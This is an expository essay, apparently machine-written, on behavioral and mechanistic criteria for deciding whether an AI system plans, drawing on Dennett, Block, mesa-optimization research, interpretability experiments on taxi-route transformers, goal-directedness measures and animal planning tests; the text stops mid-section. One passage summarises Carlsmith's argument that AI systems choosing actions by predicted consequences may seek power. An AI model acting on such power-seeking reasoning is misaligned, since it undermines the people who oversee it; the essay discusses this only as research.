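# Behavioral and mechanistic criteria for saying that an AI system plans

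## What planning is and two ways to detect it

Planning is choosing what to do now based on what it will lead to later. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers use two criteria to decide whether a system plans. Under the behavioral criterion, a system plans if an observer can predict its behavior well by treating it as choosing actions to reach goals. Under the mechanistic criterion, a system plans only if its internal computation searches over options or represents a plan that drives its actions. The two criteria rarely conflict in everyday talk about people, so speakers don't have to say which one they mean. The criteria can conflict for AI systems because very different mechanisms can produce the same purposeful-looking behavior.

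*Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) surveys the methods behind driving directions, including two that differ in when they search for a route. Dijkstra's algorithm searches when the driver asks for directions. It keeps a list of intersections ordered by their distance from the start. It repeatedly takes the nearest one off the list, follows every street out of it, and records each intersection it can now reach by a shorter route than before. When the destination comes off the list, the program has the shortest route. Compressed Path Databases do the search in advance and store, for every intersection, the first turn of the shortest path to every other intersection. During the drive, the program only looks up the stored turn for the destination at each intersection until the car arrives.

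Storing every answer in advance makes queries fast but takes an enormous amount of memory. For a map of Western Europe with 18 million intersections, Bast and colleagues estimate that a full table of precomputed answers needs about 1.2 million gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte) and 0.06 microseconds per query. Dijkstra's algorithm needs 0.4 gibibytes and about 2.2 seconds. Practical databases shrink the table by grouping neighboring destinations that share a first turn.

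A passenger could not tell from the turns which program was steering. If a road closes and the car's street map is updated, the searching program runs again on the new map and finds another route. The database still holds the old turn, which leads into the barrier, until someone recomputes the entries. Without the map update, the searching program would also send the car into the barrier.

While the roads stay unchanged, both programs have the same *policy*, the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, however that rule is implemented. Only the first program consults a *world model* when it chooses, meaning internal information that predicts what follows from actions, in this case which corner each turn leads to. Only the first runs a *search*, in which it generates several possible actions or sequences of actions, evaluates them and chooses among them. When the search ends,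 the program holds a *represented plan*, a state that encodes future actions before the car takes them. The second program's stored turns imply a whole route, but nothing in the program encodes that route before the car has driven it. The closed road puts the database *out of distribution*, in conditions that differ from those it was prepared for.

### Predicting a system by its goals

The behavioral criterion goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, the observer uses the thing's material makeup and the laws of physics, like a cook who predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock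 will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, chess players expect a chess computer to leave an undefended-looking knight alone if taking it would lose a rook a few moves later. They can seldom predict a single move with certainty this way, but they can narrow the many legal moves to a few reasonable ones.

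Dennett concludes from such successes that any system this strategy predicts reliably is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". On his view, belief is objective, but an observer can discern it only by adopting the strategy and seeing how well it predicts. Belief is still objective because the strategy's success doesn't depend on the observer's choice to adopt it. Dennett imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can calculate every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss the fact that countless other movements, or another broker, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

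A correct prediction can also be uninformative. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and predict that it will not move. The prediction would be correct but worthless, because we already knew the lectern would not move and made up the desire to fit. A usable behavioral criterion must therefore require predictive power that the observer did not already have. Dennett was writing about belief and desire in general, but we can apply the same test to planning by asking whether it helps to treat the system as choosing means to an end. On an ordinary day both route-finders pass this test, since "It will take the bridge, because that is the quickest way to the station" is a good prediction for either.

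Dennett accepts that passing this test does not settle what goes on inside the system. He points out that one can believe the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behavior and still doubt that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces it.

### Looking for a search inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known mechanistic definition in the AI safety literature. Under its definition, a system is an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Being an optimizer is therefore "a property of its internal structure", and behavior alone cannot establish it. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the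 searching. Similarly, somebody ran a search to fill the database of turns, but the database runs no search when it is used.

Hubinger and colleagues separate two kinds of objective. A system's *behavioral objective* is the one its behavior appears to optimize. More formally, it is what a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from observed actions, would recover. Everything has a behavioral objective, though it may be trivial, as with the lectern. A bottle cap, for example, scores perfectly at behaving like a bottle cap. A system's *mesa-objective* is the one its own search uses to score options, so a system that doesn't search has no mesa-objective.

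Hubinger and colleagues expect the mesa-objective to be the more reliable guide to behavior when conditions change, because the system computes its actions directly from it. That is plausible, but the closed road shows a limit. If the search relies on a wrong map, it computes wrong turns, and we can then predict from the objective where the car is trying to go but not where it ends up. They also assume that search is enough structure to produce coherent objectives, though they add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

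The definition applies to the computation that actually runs, so it is important to distinguish what engineers built from what training produced. In the leading chess and Go programs of the time, engineers wrote the tree search by hand and training supplied the heuristics that guide it. Anyone can find the search by reading the code. A neural network with no such code may have learned to search during training, but its architecture doesn't show whether it did. Hubinger and colleagues call whatever training produces the *learned algorithm*, and they give a reason why it might be a search. A list of every turn through one long maze takes up a lot of information, while a general procedure for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. A training process that favors compact solutions could therefore arrive at the general procedure even if it only ever used one maze. The architecture does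 limit what training can produce. For example, a table that learns the right output for each input separately can never be an optimizer. The mechanistic criterion is also called "architectural", which is misleading if it suggests that a system's design is enough to determine whether it plans.

The terms *model-based* and *model-free* can cause the same confusion. A choice is model-based if it is made by predicting consequences, and model-free if it is made from stored values or habits that past reward has built up. A commuter who turns left because left has usually gone well is making a model-free choice. If she instead works out that left leads to the bridge, and that the bridge is shut today, her choice is model-based. Psychologists have laboratory tests to distinguish the two. In machine learning, however, the same words describe training methods. A model-free method improves a system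 by trial and error without supplying or training a separate model of its environment. Such a method could still produce a network that has formed its own model and uses it to choose.

### Three grades of the mechanistic criterion

A mechanistic test can look for three things. The first, explicit search, is the hardest to find in a trained network. The second is less demanding. It is a represented plan, meaning an internal or written state that encodes later actions before the system takes them, regardless of how that state was produced. The third is a represented plan that causes the actions, so that altering the plan alters what the system does. If a car's dashboard displays a full route but the database of turns controls the steering, the car has the second but not the third, because changing the displayed route would not change where the car goes.

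A system can meet one of these grades without meeting all the others. A plan that causes action must be a represented plan, but a system can have either without searching, since it might recall one complete route without comparing it with any other. Search also does not guarantee a lasting plan, because a program can search, output the best next turn and discard the rest.

Research on language models mostly works with the second and third grades. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a plan would have to concern later tokens. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tests for this in two steps. Future-Token Encoding requires the model's internal activity to represent a later token in advance, and Precursor Influence requires this representation to shape the tokens before that later one. By that standard, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model,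 planned on some programming tasks and improvised on others with no clear pattern, so it may be a mistake to ask whether a model plans without naming the task. *What's the plan?* (2026) also requires causal influence for successful planning, and distinguishes *implicit* plans, held in the model's hidden activity, from *explicit* plans, which the model writes out.

The mechanistic criterion may not simply be the stricter of the two, because a model could meet it without passing a behavioral test. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the term *latent planning* for internal representations of future output that causally shape what a model writes, and warns that behavioral tests may miss them and so underestimate how much a model plans.

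### Probes, interventions and a taxi network

To apply the mechanistic criterion to a trained network, researchers examine its internal activity. They can train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a particular piece of information from that activity. A probe can succeed even when the network does not use the information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers can perform an *activation intervention*, in which they change the internal activity while the network runs and check whether its behavior changes as predicted.

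Experiments on taxi routes illustrate both methods and include a real test like the closed-road example. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next turn of taxi rides through Manhattan. The network that learned from shortest routes found the shortest path for 97 percent of new pairs of origin and destination. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of its chosen turns with random legal ones. When they replaced one turn in a hundred, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent, and when they replaced one in ten, it fell to 8 percent. Anyone who thought the network planned its routes would have expected it to handle the detours much better. Yet a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from this network's activity in 91 percent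 of cases.

A second network, trained on random routes through the city, handled detours far better. But the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets and flyovers, and they concluded that the network had not recovered the layout of Manhattan. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's internal activity and found an accurate map. When a taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the activity pattern for its true intersection and added the pattern for another intersection from which a different turn would reach the same destination. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn for the substituted intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8 percent of trials when the added pattern belonged to a random intersection.

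Beckmann and colleagues also found what they call a goal compass, activity that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. They found that the network's illegal turns came largely from losing track of its position, especially late in long rides when it was still far from the destination. The behavioral evidence had recorded the failures accurately but was misleading about their cause. The shortest-path network had the poor map, despite its near-perfect routes. The researchers could read only 12.7 percent of its intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy, compared with 99.6 percent for the network that learned from wandering.

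The parts that Beckmann and colleagues describe are a map, a running estimate of position and a compass. A driver with these could get across town without planning a route, by taking the open street at each corner that points most nearly the right way. None of these parts compares routes or encodes the turns to come. On this evidence, the network has a world model that drives its behavior, but it meets none of the three grades.

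### Agentic planning

In the debate over catastrophic risk, the usual term is *agentic planning*. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines it as making and executing plans "in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world", which he does not take to require explicit search. The definition matters because a system that selects actions for their predicted consequences may have reason to gain power, since power helps with a wide range of objectives. This argument also depends on what such systems will do in situations that nobody has yet observed. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on jbkjr's (2021) summary of Dennett, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, objected that the intentional stance alone gives no reason to expect past patterns of behavior to continue in new situations.

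## Lookup tables and thermostats as tests of a purely behavioral criterion

Critics of a purely behavioral criterion object that a system could behave perfectly with nothing inside it that deserves to be called thinking or planning. They also object that if a system passes whenever some goal fits its behavior, everything passes, including a thermostat.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that converses well without thinking. He uses it to argue against the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Simple programs can fool judges, so Block first improves the test. In his version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The result no longer depends on whether a judge thinks of good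 questions. People who are paralyzed or pretending to be stupid still count as intelligent, because they still have the capacity.

To build the machine, programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party's contributions all make sense. They might write that party's lines by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one at random and types its fourth. A smaller version stores a tree with only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point.

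Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and recorded it for exactly that conversation. A two-way radio also emits sensible replies that it didn't think up, but they come from a person who hears the questions, whereas Block's programmers finished their work before the conversation started. He infers that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He does not require a thinker to process information as humans do, and he would call Martians with very different minds intelligent.

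The argument also applies to planning. Suppose the interrogator offers to buy a house from the machine. The machine's early remarks would set up later ones, because the programmers chose them with the later ones in mind, and an observer could predict them by assuming that the machine wants a high price. It would therefore count as a planner under the behavioral criterion. But the machine only looks for a match in its list and never compares replies by where they lead. It also doesn't commit to anything, since it chooses a stored conversation again at every turn.

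A closed road showed that the route-finding database was only looking up stored answers, because its makers had not prepared for a closure. Block's programmers have prepared replies to everything that anyone could type within the hour, so no conversation of that length can show that his machine is doing the same.

### How large the table would be

Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He makes the admittedly arbitrary assumptions that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

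The tree is smaller, because only the interrogator's 50 sentences branch, but it still contains 10^750 complete conversations. Even if every atom in the universe could store one reply, the machine would run out of atoms at the interrogator's sixth sentence. The database of turns for Western Europe needs only about 3 × 10^14 entries, because the right turn depends only on the car's location and destination. The right reply in a conversation can depend on everything said so far, so each exchange multiplies the number of entries.

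Block argues that it doesn't matter whether anyone could build his machine, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He adds that the limits on storage come from physics, not psychology. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit in a space the size of a head, and human minds could still work exactly as they do now. He also thinks a smaller machine might do as well as most people, who misread sentences, get bored and ramble. It could use a limited vocabulary and combine a smaller tree with a set of conversational tricks. He concedes that these measures only postpone the explosion in size.

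Dennett, responding to an early version of Block's paper at a 1978 conference, proposed an amendment requiring the system to produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it places a condition on internal processing. He also finds the condition hard to state. Some version of his machine might qualify if the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but human minds might not meet a requirement to avoid it altogether.

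*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. If so, a behavioral criterion could exclude the machine without anyone examining its internals. But anyone making this argument would have to find something wrong with what the machine says, and Block allows the programmers to store any hour-long conversation that an intelligent person could have.

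Block's argument is strong against the claim that planning consists in behaving a certain way, but much weaker against using behavior as evidence about a real machine. A system that handles far more situations than it could store answers for must work out some of its answers. Such behavior rules out a pure lookup table, but it doesn't show that the system searches, since the system could rely on shortcuts like the taxi network's compass.

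### Thermostats and twitching robots

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) defended attributing beliefs to machines, if done conservatively. He held that a thermostat can have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is fine. If we also attribute to it a desire for the set temperature, we can correctly predict that it will turn on the heating in a cold room, but it is much less clear that we learn anything by describing it this way.

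Utility functions make the problem more general. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent maximizes expected utility if it always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of these numbers. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that any agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways can be described as doing this. Some people concluded that a very capable AI system would have to pursue goals, because it would have no exploitable inconsistencies left. Rohin Shah objected that this does not follow, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from AI Impacts, restates his objection with the example of a creature that just twitches.

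It is easy to construct the function. Take a robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator, and let *h* stand for everything that has happened up to a given moment. Define the utility of an action *a* after history *h* as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if *a* is what the robot does after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the robot twitches left, right, left, left, and its utility function gives one point for each twitch that matches this sequence. The robot earns four points, and each of the other 15 possible sequences would earn three or fewer, so the robot has maximized its utility. But we could write this function only after watching the robot, and the function doesn't help us predict the fifth twitch.

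The trick works because the function scores whole histories, including the robot's own actions. It would fail if utility could depend only on the state of the world at a moment, with no log of past actions, but the theorem does not impose that restriction. AI Impacts argues against Shah that considerations of coherence still push systems toward goal-directed behavior. This claim concerns how systems will develop, and it can be true even though checking whether some utility function fits a system's behavior is useless as a test of whether the system plans.

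### Patterns as compression

The usual repair is to require the goal description to be shorter than a plain record of the behavior, or to predict better than a simpler description. Dennett (1991) bases his account of belief on this idea in *Real Patterns*. He shows six pictures of 900 dots each, all made by a program that printed ten rows of dots, alternating ten black with ten white, and then corrupted some at random. The share of corrupted dots ranges from 1 percent in the clearest picture to 50 percent in the worst.

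Sending any of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits. The clearest one can be sent in fewer bits by describing the black and white squares and then listing the exceptions. By the standard formula of information theory, the exceptions take about 73 bits if 1 percent of the dots are wrong and about 730 bits if a quarter are wrong. At 50 percent they take the full 900 bits, so describing the squares saves nothing.

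Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing it dot by dot, whether or not anyone has found that description. Patterns in behavior, including beliefs and desires, are objective in this sense. Observers can still choose different patterns. One may use a simple pattern and tolerate many errors, while another uses a more detailed pattern and makes fewer. Both could get rich by betting on their predictions, and Dennett sees no further fact that would make one right and the other wrong.

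The twitching robot's utility function fails this test because it is as long as the record of twitches. The thermostat is a borderline case. Block's machine passes easily, since "it wants a high price" replaces an astronomical number of stored replies. Requiring compression therefore keeps the criterion from admitting every system, but it does not resolve Block's objection.

### Agents against devices

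Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison with a simpler rival into a formula. A *device* description is a rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Let D be the average probability that the device descriptions assign to the observed actions, weighted by how plausible each description was beforehand, and let A be the same average for the agent descriptions. If the observer starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, then by Bayes' rule:

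P(agent, given the behavior) = A / (A + D)

We can work this out by hand for the mouse used as the running example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). The mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right, and moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes to the cheese in each of ten runs, five with the cheese on each side.

- **Device:** The observer must learn separately what the mouse does when the cheese is on the left and when it is on the right. If every tendency from "always left" to "always right" is equally likely at the outset, five identical moves have probability 1/6 on each side. D is therefore 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36.
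- **Agent:** The observer has to learn only how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. If every level of reliability is equally likely, ten successes out of ten have probability 1/11, so A = 1/11.

The formula gives a probability of 36/47, or about 77 percent, that the mouse is an agent. After a single run it would be 50 percent, and after 100 perfect runs about 96 percent. The goal description scores higher because it covers both cases with one fact. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge", since the mechanical description, "if it is too cold, heat", is about as simple as the goal description, "keep the temperature near the setting". The goal description has a much clearer advantage for the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays well even without its tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it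 wants to win at Go" is short.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a computer-drawn grid with walls and four colored balloons, where each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it. The researchers scored each kind of description by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed path, so a lower score meant a better fit.

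| Path | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path favors the agent description by more than 900 to 1, and the circles favor the device by more than 200 million to 1. The random path is in effect the twitching robot, and the method gives a 92 percent probability that it is a device. That figure is less informative than it looks, because the formula divides all the probability between agent and device even when neither description captures a pattern. Guessing each of the 100 moves at random from four options would score 138.6, which is better than either description's score.

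The verdicts also depend on which descriptions the observer allows. On another path, the system headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The device description scored 64.5 and the agent description 92.1, so the system looked like a device. When the researchers let agents change goals along the way, the agent score improved to 30.3 and the system looked like an agent. If an observer with unlimited computing power allows every possible program as a device, some of those programs will work out the best action for a goal, so the device description can never be much worse than the agent one. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer. They also assume that we already know where the system begins and ends. Chris Leong pointed out in a comment on jbkjr's essay that a metal ball steered with a magnet can look like an agent.

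### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal description with random guessing instead of with a device. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given utility function, they construct a family of model agents that pursue it with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. A number β, the rationality parameter, sets the competence. At β = 0 the model agent acts at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. The score is the predictive advantage of whichever model agent fits best:

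MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log πᵦ(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here πᵦ is the probability the model agent assigns to the action, *n* is the number of available actions, the sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over what the real system does.

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, and cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting model agent also goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, which requires β = log 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative, so the utility function predicts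 its behavior just as well.

The mouse with the perfect score could be running a table with two entries, one for cheese on the left and one for cheese on the right. MEG depends only on the policy, so Block's objection applies to it in full. MEG deals better with the twitching robot, because random twitching scores 0 and no system can score above 0 for a utility function over things it cannot affect. But if the utility function may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing variables that exclude the actions, such as positions on a grid. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would therefore tell us little.

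"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which wind can blow the agent toward a cliff. Scores fell toward zero as the agent's moves became more random. When the target area was enlarged, even the optimal policy scored lower for the goal of reaching it, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed high when the utility function was fitted to the agent's behavior instead of fixed in advance. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching just those squares predicted its path better than the goal of reaching any part of the target area.

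Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a measure that would be easier to compute. They ask how much more likely a policy is to come from picking a random reward function and solving for a near-optimal policy than from picking a policy at random, and they estimate this ratio with a trained classifier. In 10,000 random decision problems with ten states each, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed put, which optimal policies tended not to do. They also tested copies of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B that they had trained with feedback on either one token per answer or all of them. Their classifier could tell the copies apart, even on a different set of math problems, but it read the models' internal activity, so this was no longer a behavioral test. It also detected a difference in training, which served as a stand-in for a difference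 in goals.

All these scores describe a system in the conditions where it was measured. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. A utility function can also predict behavior well just because it happens to match the real goal in the conditions tested. They suggest that reverse-engineering a network's algorithm might reveal goals that hold up when conditions change, though in 2024 they judged behavioral measures more practical. In response to Shah's complaint about new situations, jbkjr proposed requiring the goal description to keep predicting behavior out of distribution. He wrote that such a description would have to mirror the actual causes of the behavior as closely as possible.

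## Behavioral tests for planning in animals and learning algorithms

A rat that runs straight to food may have worked out the route, or it may be repeating a run that led to food before. Psychologists could not look inside the rat for a plan, so they designed tests in which an animal that plans would behave differently from one acting out of habit. When researchers later gave the same tests to simple learning algorithms, several passed without planning.

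### Mazes without food

Clark Hull thought that animals learn links between stimuli and responses. In his theory, a link gets stronger each time the response reduces a drive such as hunger, until the stimulus triggers the response automatically. His rival Edward Tolman thought that rats learn how the parts of a maze are related and use this knowledge, which he came to call a cognitive map, to choose where to go.

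*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes a test that separates the two views using a plus-shaped maze. During training, the rat always starts at the north end and finds food at the west end. It could be learning to turn right at the crossing or to go to that spot in the room, since both lead to the food. The experimenter then starts the rat from the south end. If the rat has learned the turn, it goes to the east arm, and if it has learned the place, it goes to the west arm.

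Rats show both kinds of learning, and Goodman reports that the amount of training, the visible surroundings and the rat's emotional arousal all affect which kind dominates. Going west is only weak evidence of planning, since a rat could get there by heading for a landmark without planning a route.

Latent learning was harder for Hull to explain. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the classic experiments, which Hugh Blodgett began in 1929 and Tolman extended. Rats explored a maze without food, and their performance improved abruptly when the experimenters later put food in it. On Hull's theory, the earlier exploration should not have built a habit of running to the food's future location, because it didn't reduce hunger. The rats must have learned something about the layout before they had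 any use for it. This is good evidence that they had a world model, but it doesn't show how they used it to choose a path.

### Making the reward worthless

Outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used with rats in 1981, tests whether an animal acts to get a particular result. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers. A rat learns that one lever delivers pellets of one flavor and the other delivers pellets of another. The experimenter then pairs one flavor with illness while the rat has no access to the levers. Afterward, the rat can press both levers again, but neither delivers anything.

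The test must withhold the pellets because if the lever still delivered the spoiled flavor, even a rat with no idea of what each lever produces would soon learn from the bad taste to press it less. Without pellets, the rat can't learn anything new about that lever in particular. It can prefer the other lever only by combining two things it learned separately: that this lever produces this flavor, and that this flavor is now bad. The second lever is a control, because illness or disappointment might make the rat press less in general.

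Rats usually pass this test early in training. After long training under some conditions, they often fail it and keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want. Psychologists interpret this as a shift from goal-directed action to habit.

Failing a devaluation test can also mean that the devaluation didn't work. In several human studies, participants earned snacks by pressing keys and then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Many kept pressing the key for that snack, and two research teams concluded that a single day of training was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with money. Pressing the right key earned gold or diamonds, both worth cash, until participants got a message that gold would now reduce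 their earnings.

Of the 107 people in the analysis, 36 changed their pressing relatively little. If they were acting out of habit, such people should have been more common after longer training, but they made up 24 of the 55 who trained for one day and 12 of the 52 who trained for three. As a group, they rated the devalued outcome as less unpleasant than the other participants did. Across all participants, the better the devaluation had worked, the more behavior changed (a correlation of 0.32). The same correlation was 0.20 and 0.28 in the data from two of the snack studies. These correlations are modest and come from exploratory analyses, so some participants may still have formed a habit, but they do show that the test can mistake goal-directed action for habit when the experimenter is wrong about what the subject wants.

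### The two-step task

Devaluation gives one main comparison per subject. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed a task in 2011 that repeats a similar comparison hundreds of times. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, describe each round as follows:

1. The participant chooses between two options, A and B.
2. Option A leads to state *a* on 70 percent of trials (a common transition) and to state *b* on the other 30 percent (a rare one). For option B the percentages are reversed.
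3. In the state they reach, the participant chooses between two further options, which may or may not pay a reward. The chance of a reward from each option drifts slowly between 25 and 75 percent.

The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a diversion takes someone on the harbor bus to the market, and she has a wonderful time there. She will board the harbor bus again if she only remembers that boarding it turned out well, but she will take the market bus if she thinks about where the buses normally go.

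In a numerical version of the same situation, every value starts at 0.5, and each new outcome moves a value halfway toward 1 if there is a reward or halfway toward 0 if there is none. The participant chooses A, a rare transition leads to *b*, and an option there gives a reward.

- **Model-free:** The reward raises the value of the action that came before it. A rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and B stays at 0.5, so the best choice is A again.
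- **Model-based:** The reward raises the value of state *b* to 0.75, while *a* stays at 0.5. The value of each action is the average value of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. For A this is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and for B it is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. The best choice is now B.

Real choices are noisy. Under the standard choice rule, with the noise setting that Akam and colleagues gave their model-based agent, the model-free chooser would stay with A about 78 percent of the time and the model-based one would switch to B about 62 percent of the time. Researchers therefore average over many trials and look for this pattern:

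| Previous trial | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Stay | Stay |
| Rare transition, reward | Stay | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Stay |

People show a mixture of the two. They are more likely to repeat a choice after a reward, but this effect depends partly on whether the transition was common or rare.

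### Model-free agents that look model-based

Akam and colleagues simulated the task with agents they had programmed themselves and found that planning brought essentially no more reward than model-free learning. With settings tuned for reward, the model-free agent was rewarded on 55.8% of trials and the model-based agent on 55.7%, compared with 50% for an agent that chose at random. Kool and colleagues also found no advantage for planning across a wide range of settings. This matters for animal research because animals tend to abandon complicated strategies that bring no extra reward.

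Researchers who want to use the task with animals therefore have a reason to make it more rewarding. Akam and colleagues studied a reduced version in which common transitions happen 80 percent of the time and each second-step state offers only one action. One state gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the two swap every 50 trials. The model-free agent had a reward rate of 0.594 and the model-based agent 0.649. But the model-free agent now also produced the model-based pattern, even though it ignored whether a transition was common or rare.

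The difference in staying comes from what the agent had learned before the trial. The correct action is the one that usually leads to the better state. The probability of a common transition followed by a reward is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the agent chose correctly and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if it did not. For a rare transition followed by a reward, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.16. Rewarded common trials therefore come mostly from periods when the agent already strongly favors the correct action, so it will probably stay. Rewarded rare trials come more often from periods when it is undecided or has just tried the worse option. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a statistical correction for whether the previous choice was correct removes the false pattern for this agent and leaves a real one for the model-based agent.

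The correction does not distinguish two other agents from a planner. The "reward-as-cue" agent uses the outcome of one trial as a signal for the next. By trial and error, it learns a lookup table of which first choice works best after each of four outcomes: reward in *a*, no reward in *a*, reward in *b*, and no reward in *b*. It ends up choosing A after a reward in *a* or a failure in *b*, and B after a reward in *b* or a failure in *a*. In the worked example, where choosing A led to a reward in *b*, it switches to B as a planner would.

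This agent can be distinguished from a model-based agent because only the most recent trial affects its choice, whereas a model-based agent's choices also reflect earlier trials, with gradually decreasing weight. The "latent-state" agent can't be distinguished this way, because evidence from earlier trials fades gradually from its choices too. It assumes that the world is always in one of two hidden conditions, "*a* is good" or "*b* is good", and updates the probability of each after every trial. If the two conditions start equally probable and it gets a reward in *b*, the probability that *b* is good rises to 80 percent, before a small adjustment for the chance that the condition has just switched. It then applies a fixed rule, usually choosing A when *a* is probably good and B when *b* is. It never predicts where an action will lead, yet on the reduced task it earned about as much reward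 as the model-based agent.

Akam and colleagues could still tell these two agents apart by fitting a model of each to the choices and seeing which fitted better. But they had 100,000 simulated trials per agent, while a typical human participant completes about 200. They think most human results probably don't reflect such shortcuts, because the participants had little practice and the experimenters had explained the task to them. Animals need long training, which gives them time to discover the shortcuts. One remedy is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that A starts leading mostly to *b*. A reward in *b* then no longer always favors the same first choice, and a latent-state agent would have to track a more complicated set of hidden conditions.

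### Storing where actions lead

The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, lies between habit and planning. For each action, the agent stores how often it can expect to visit each later state. It stores the current reward of each state separately and multiplies the two when it chooses:

value of an action = sum over later states of (expected visits to the state × reward in the state)

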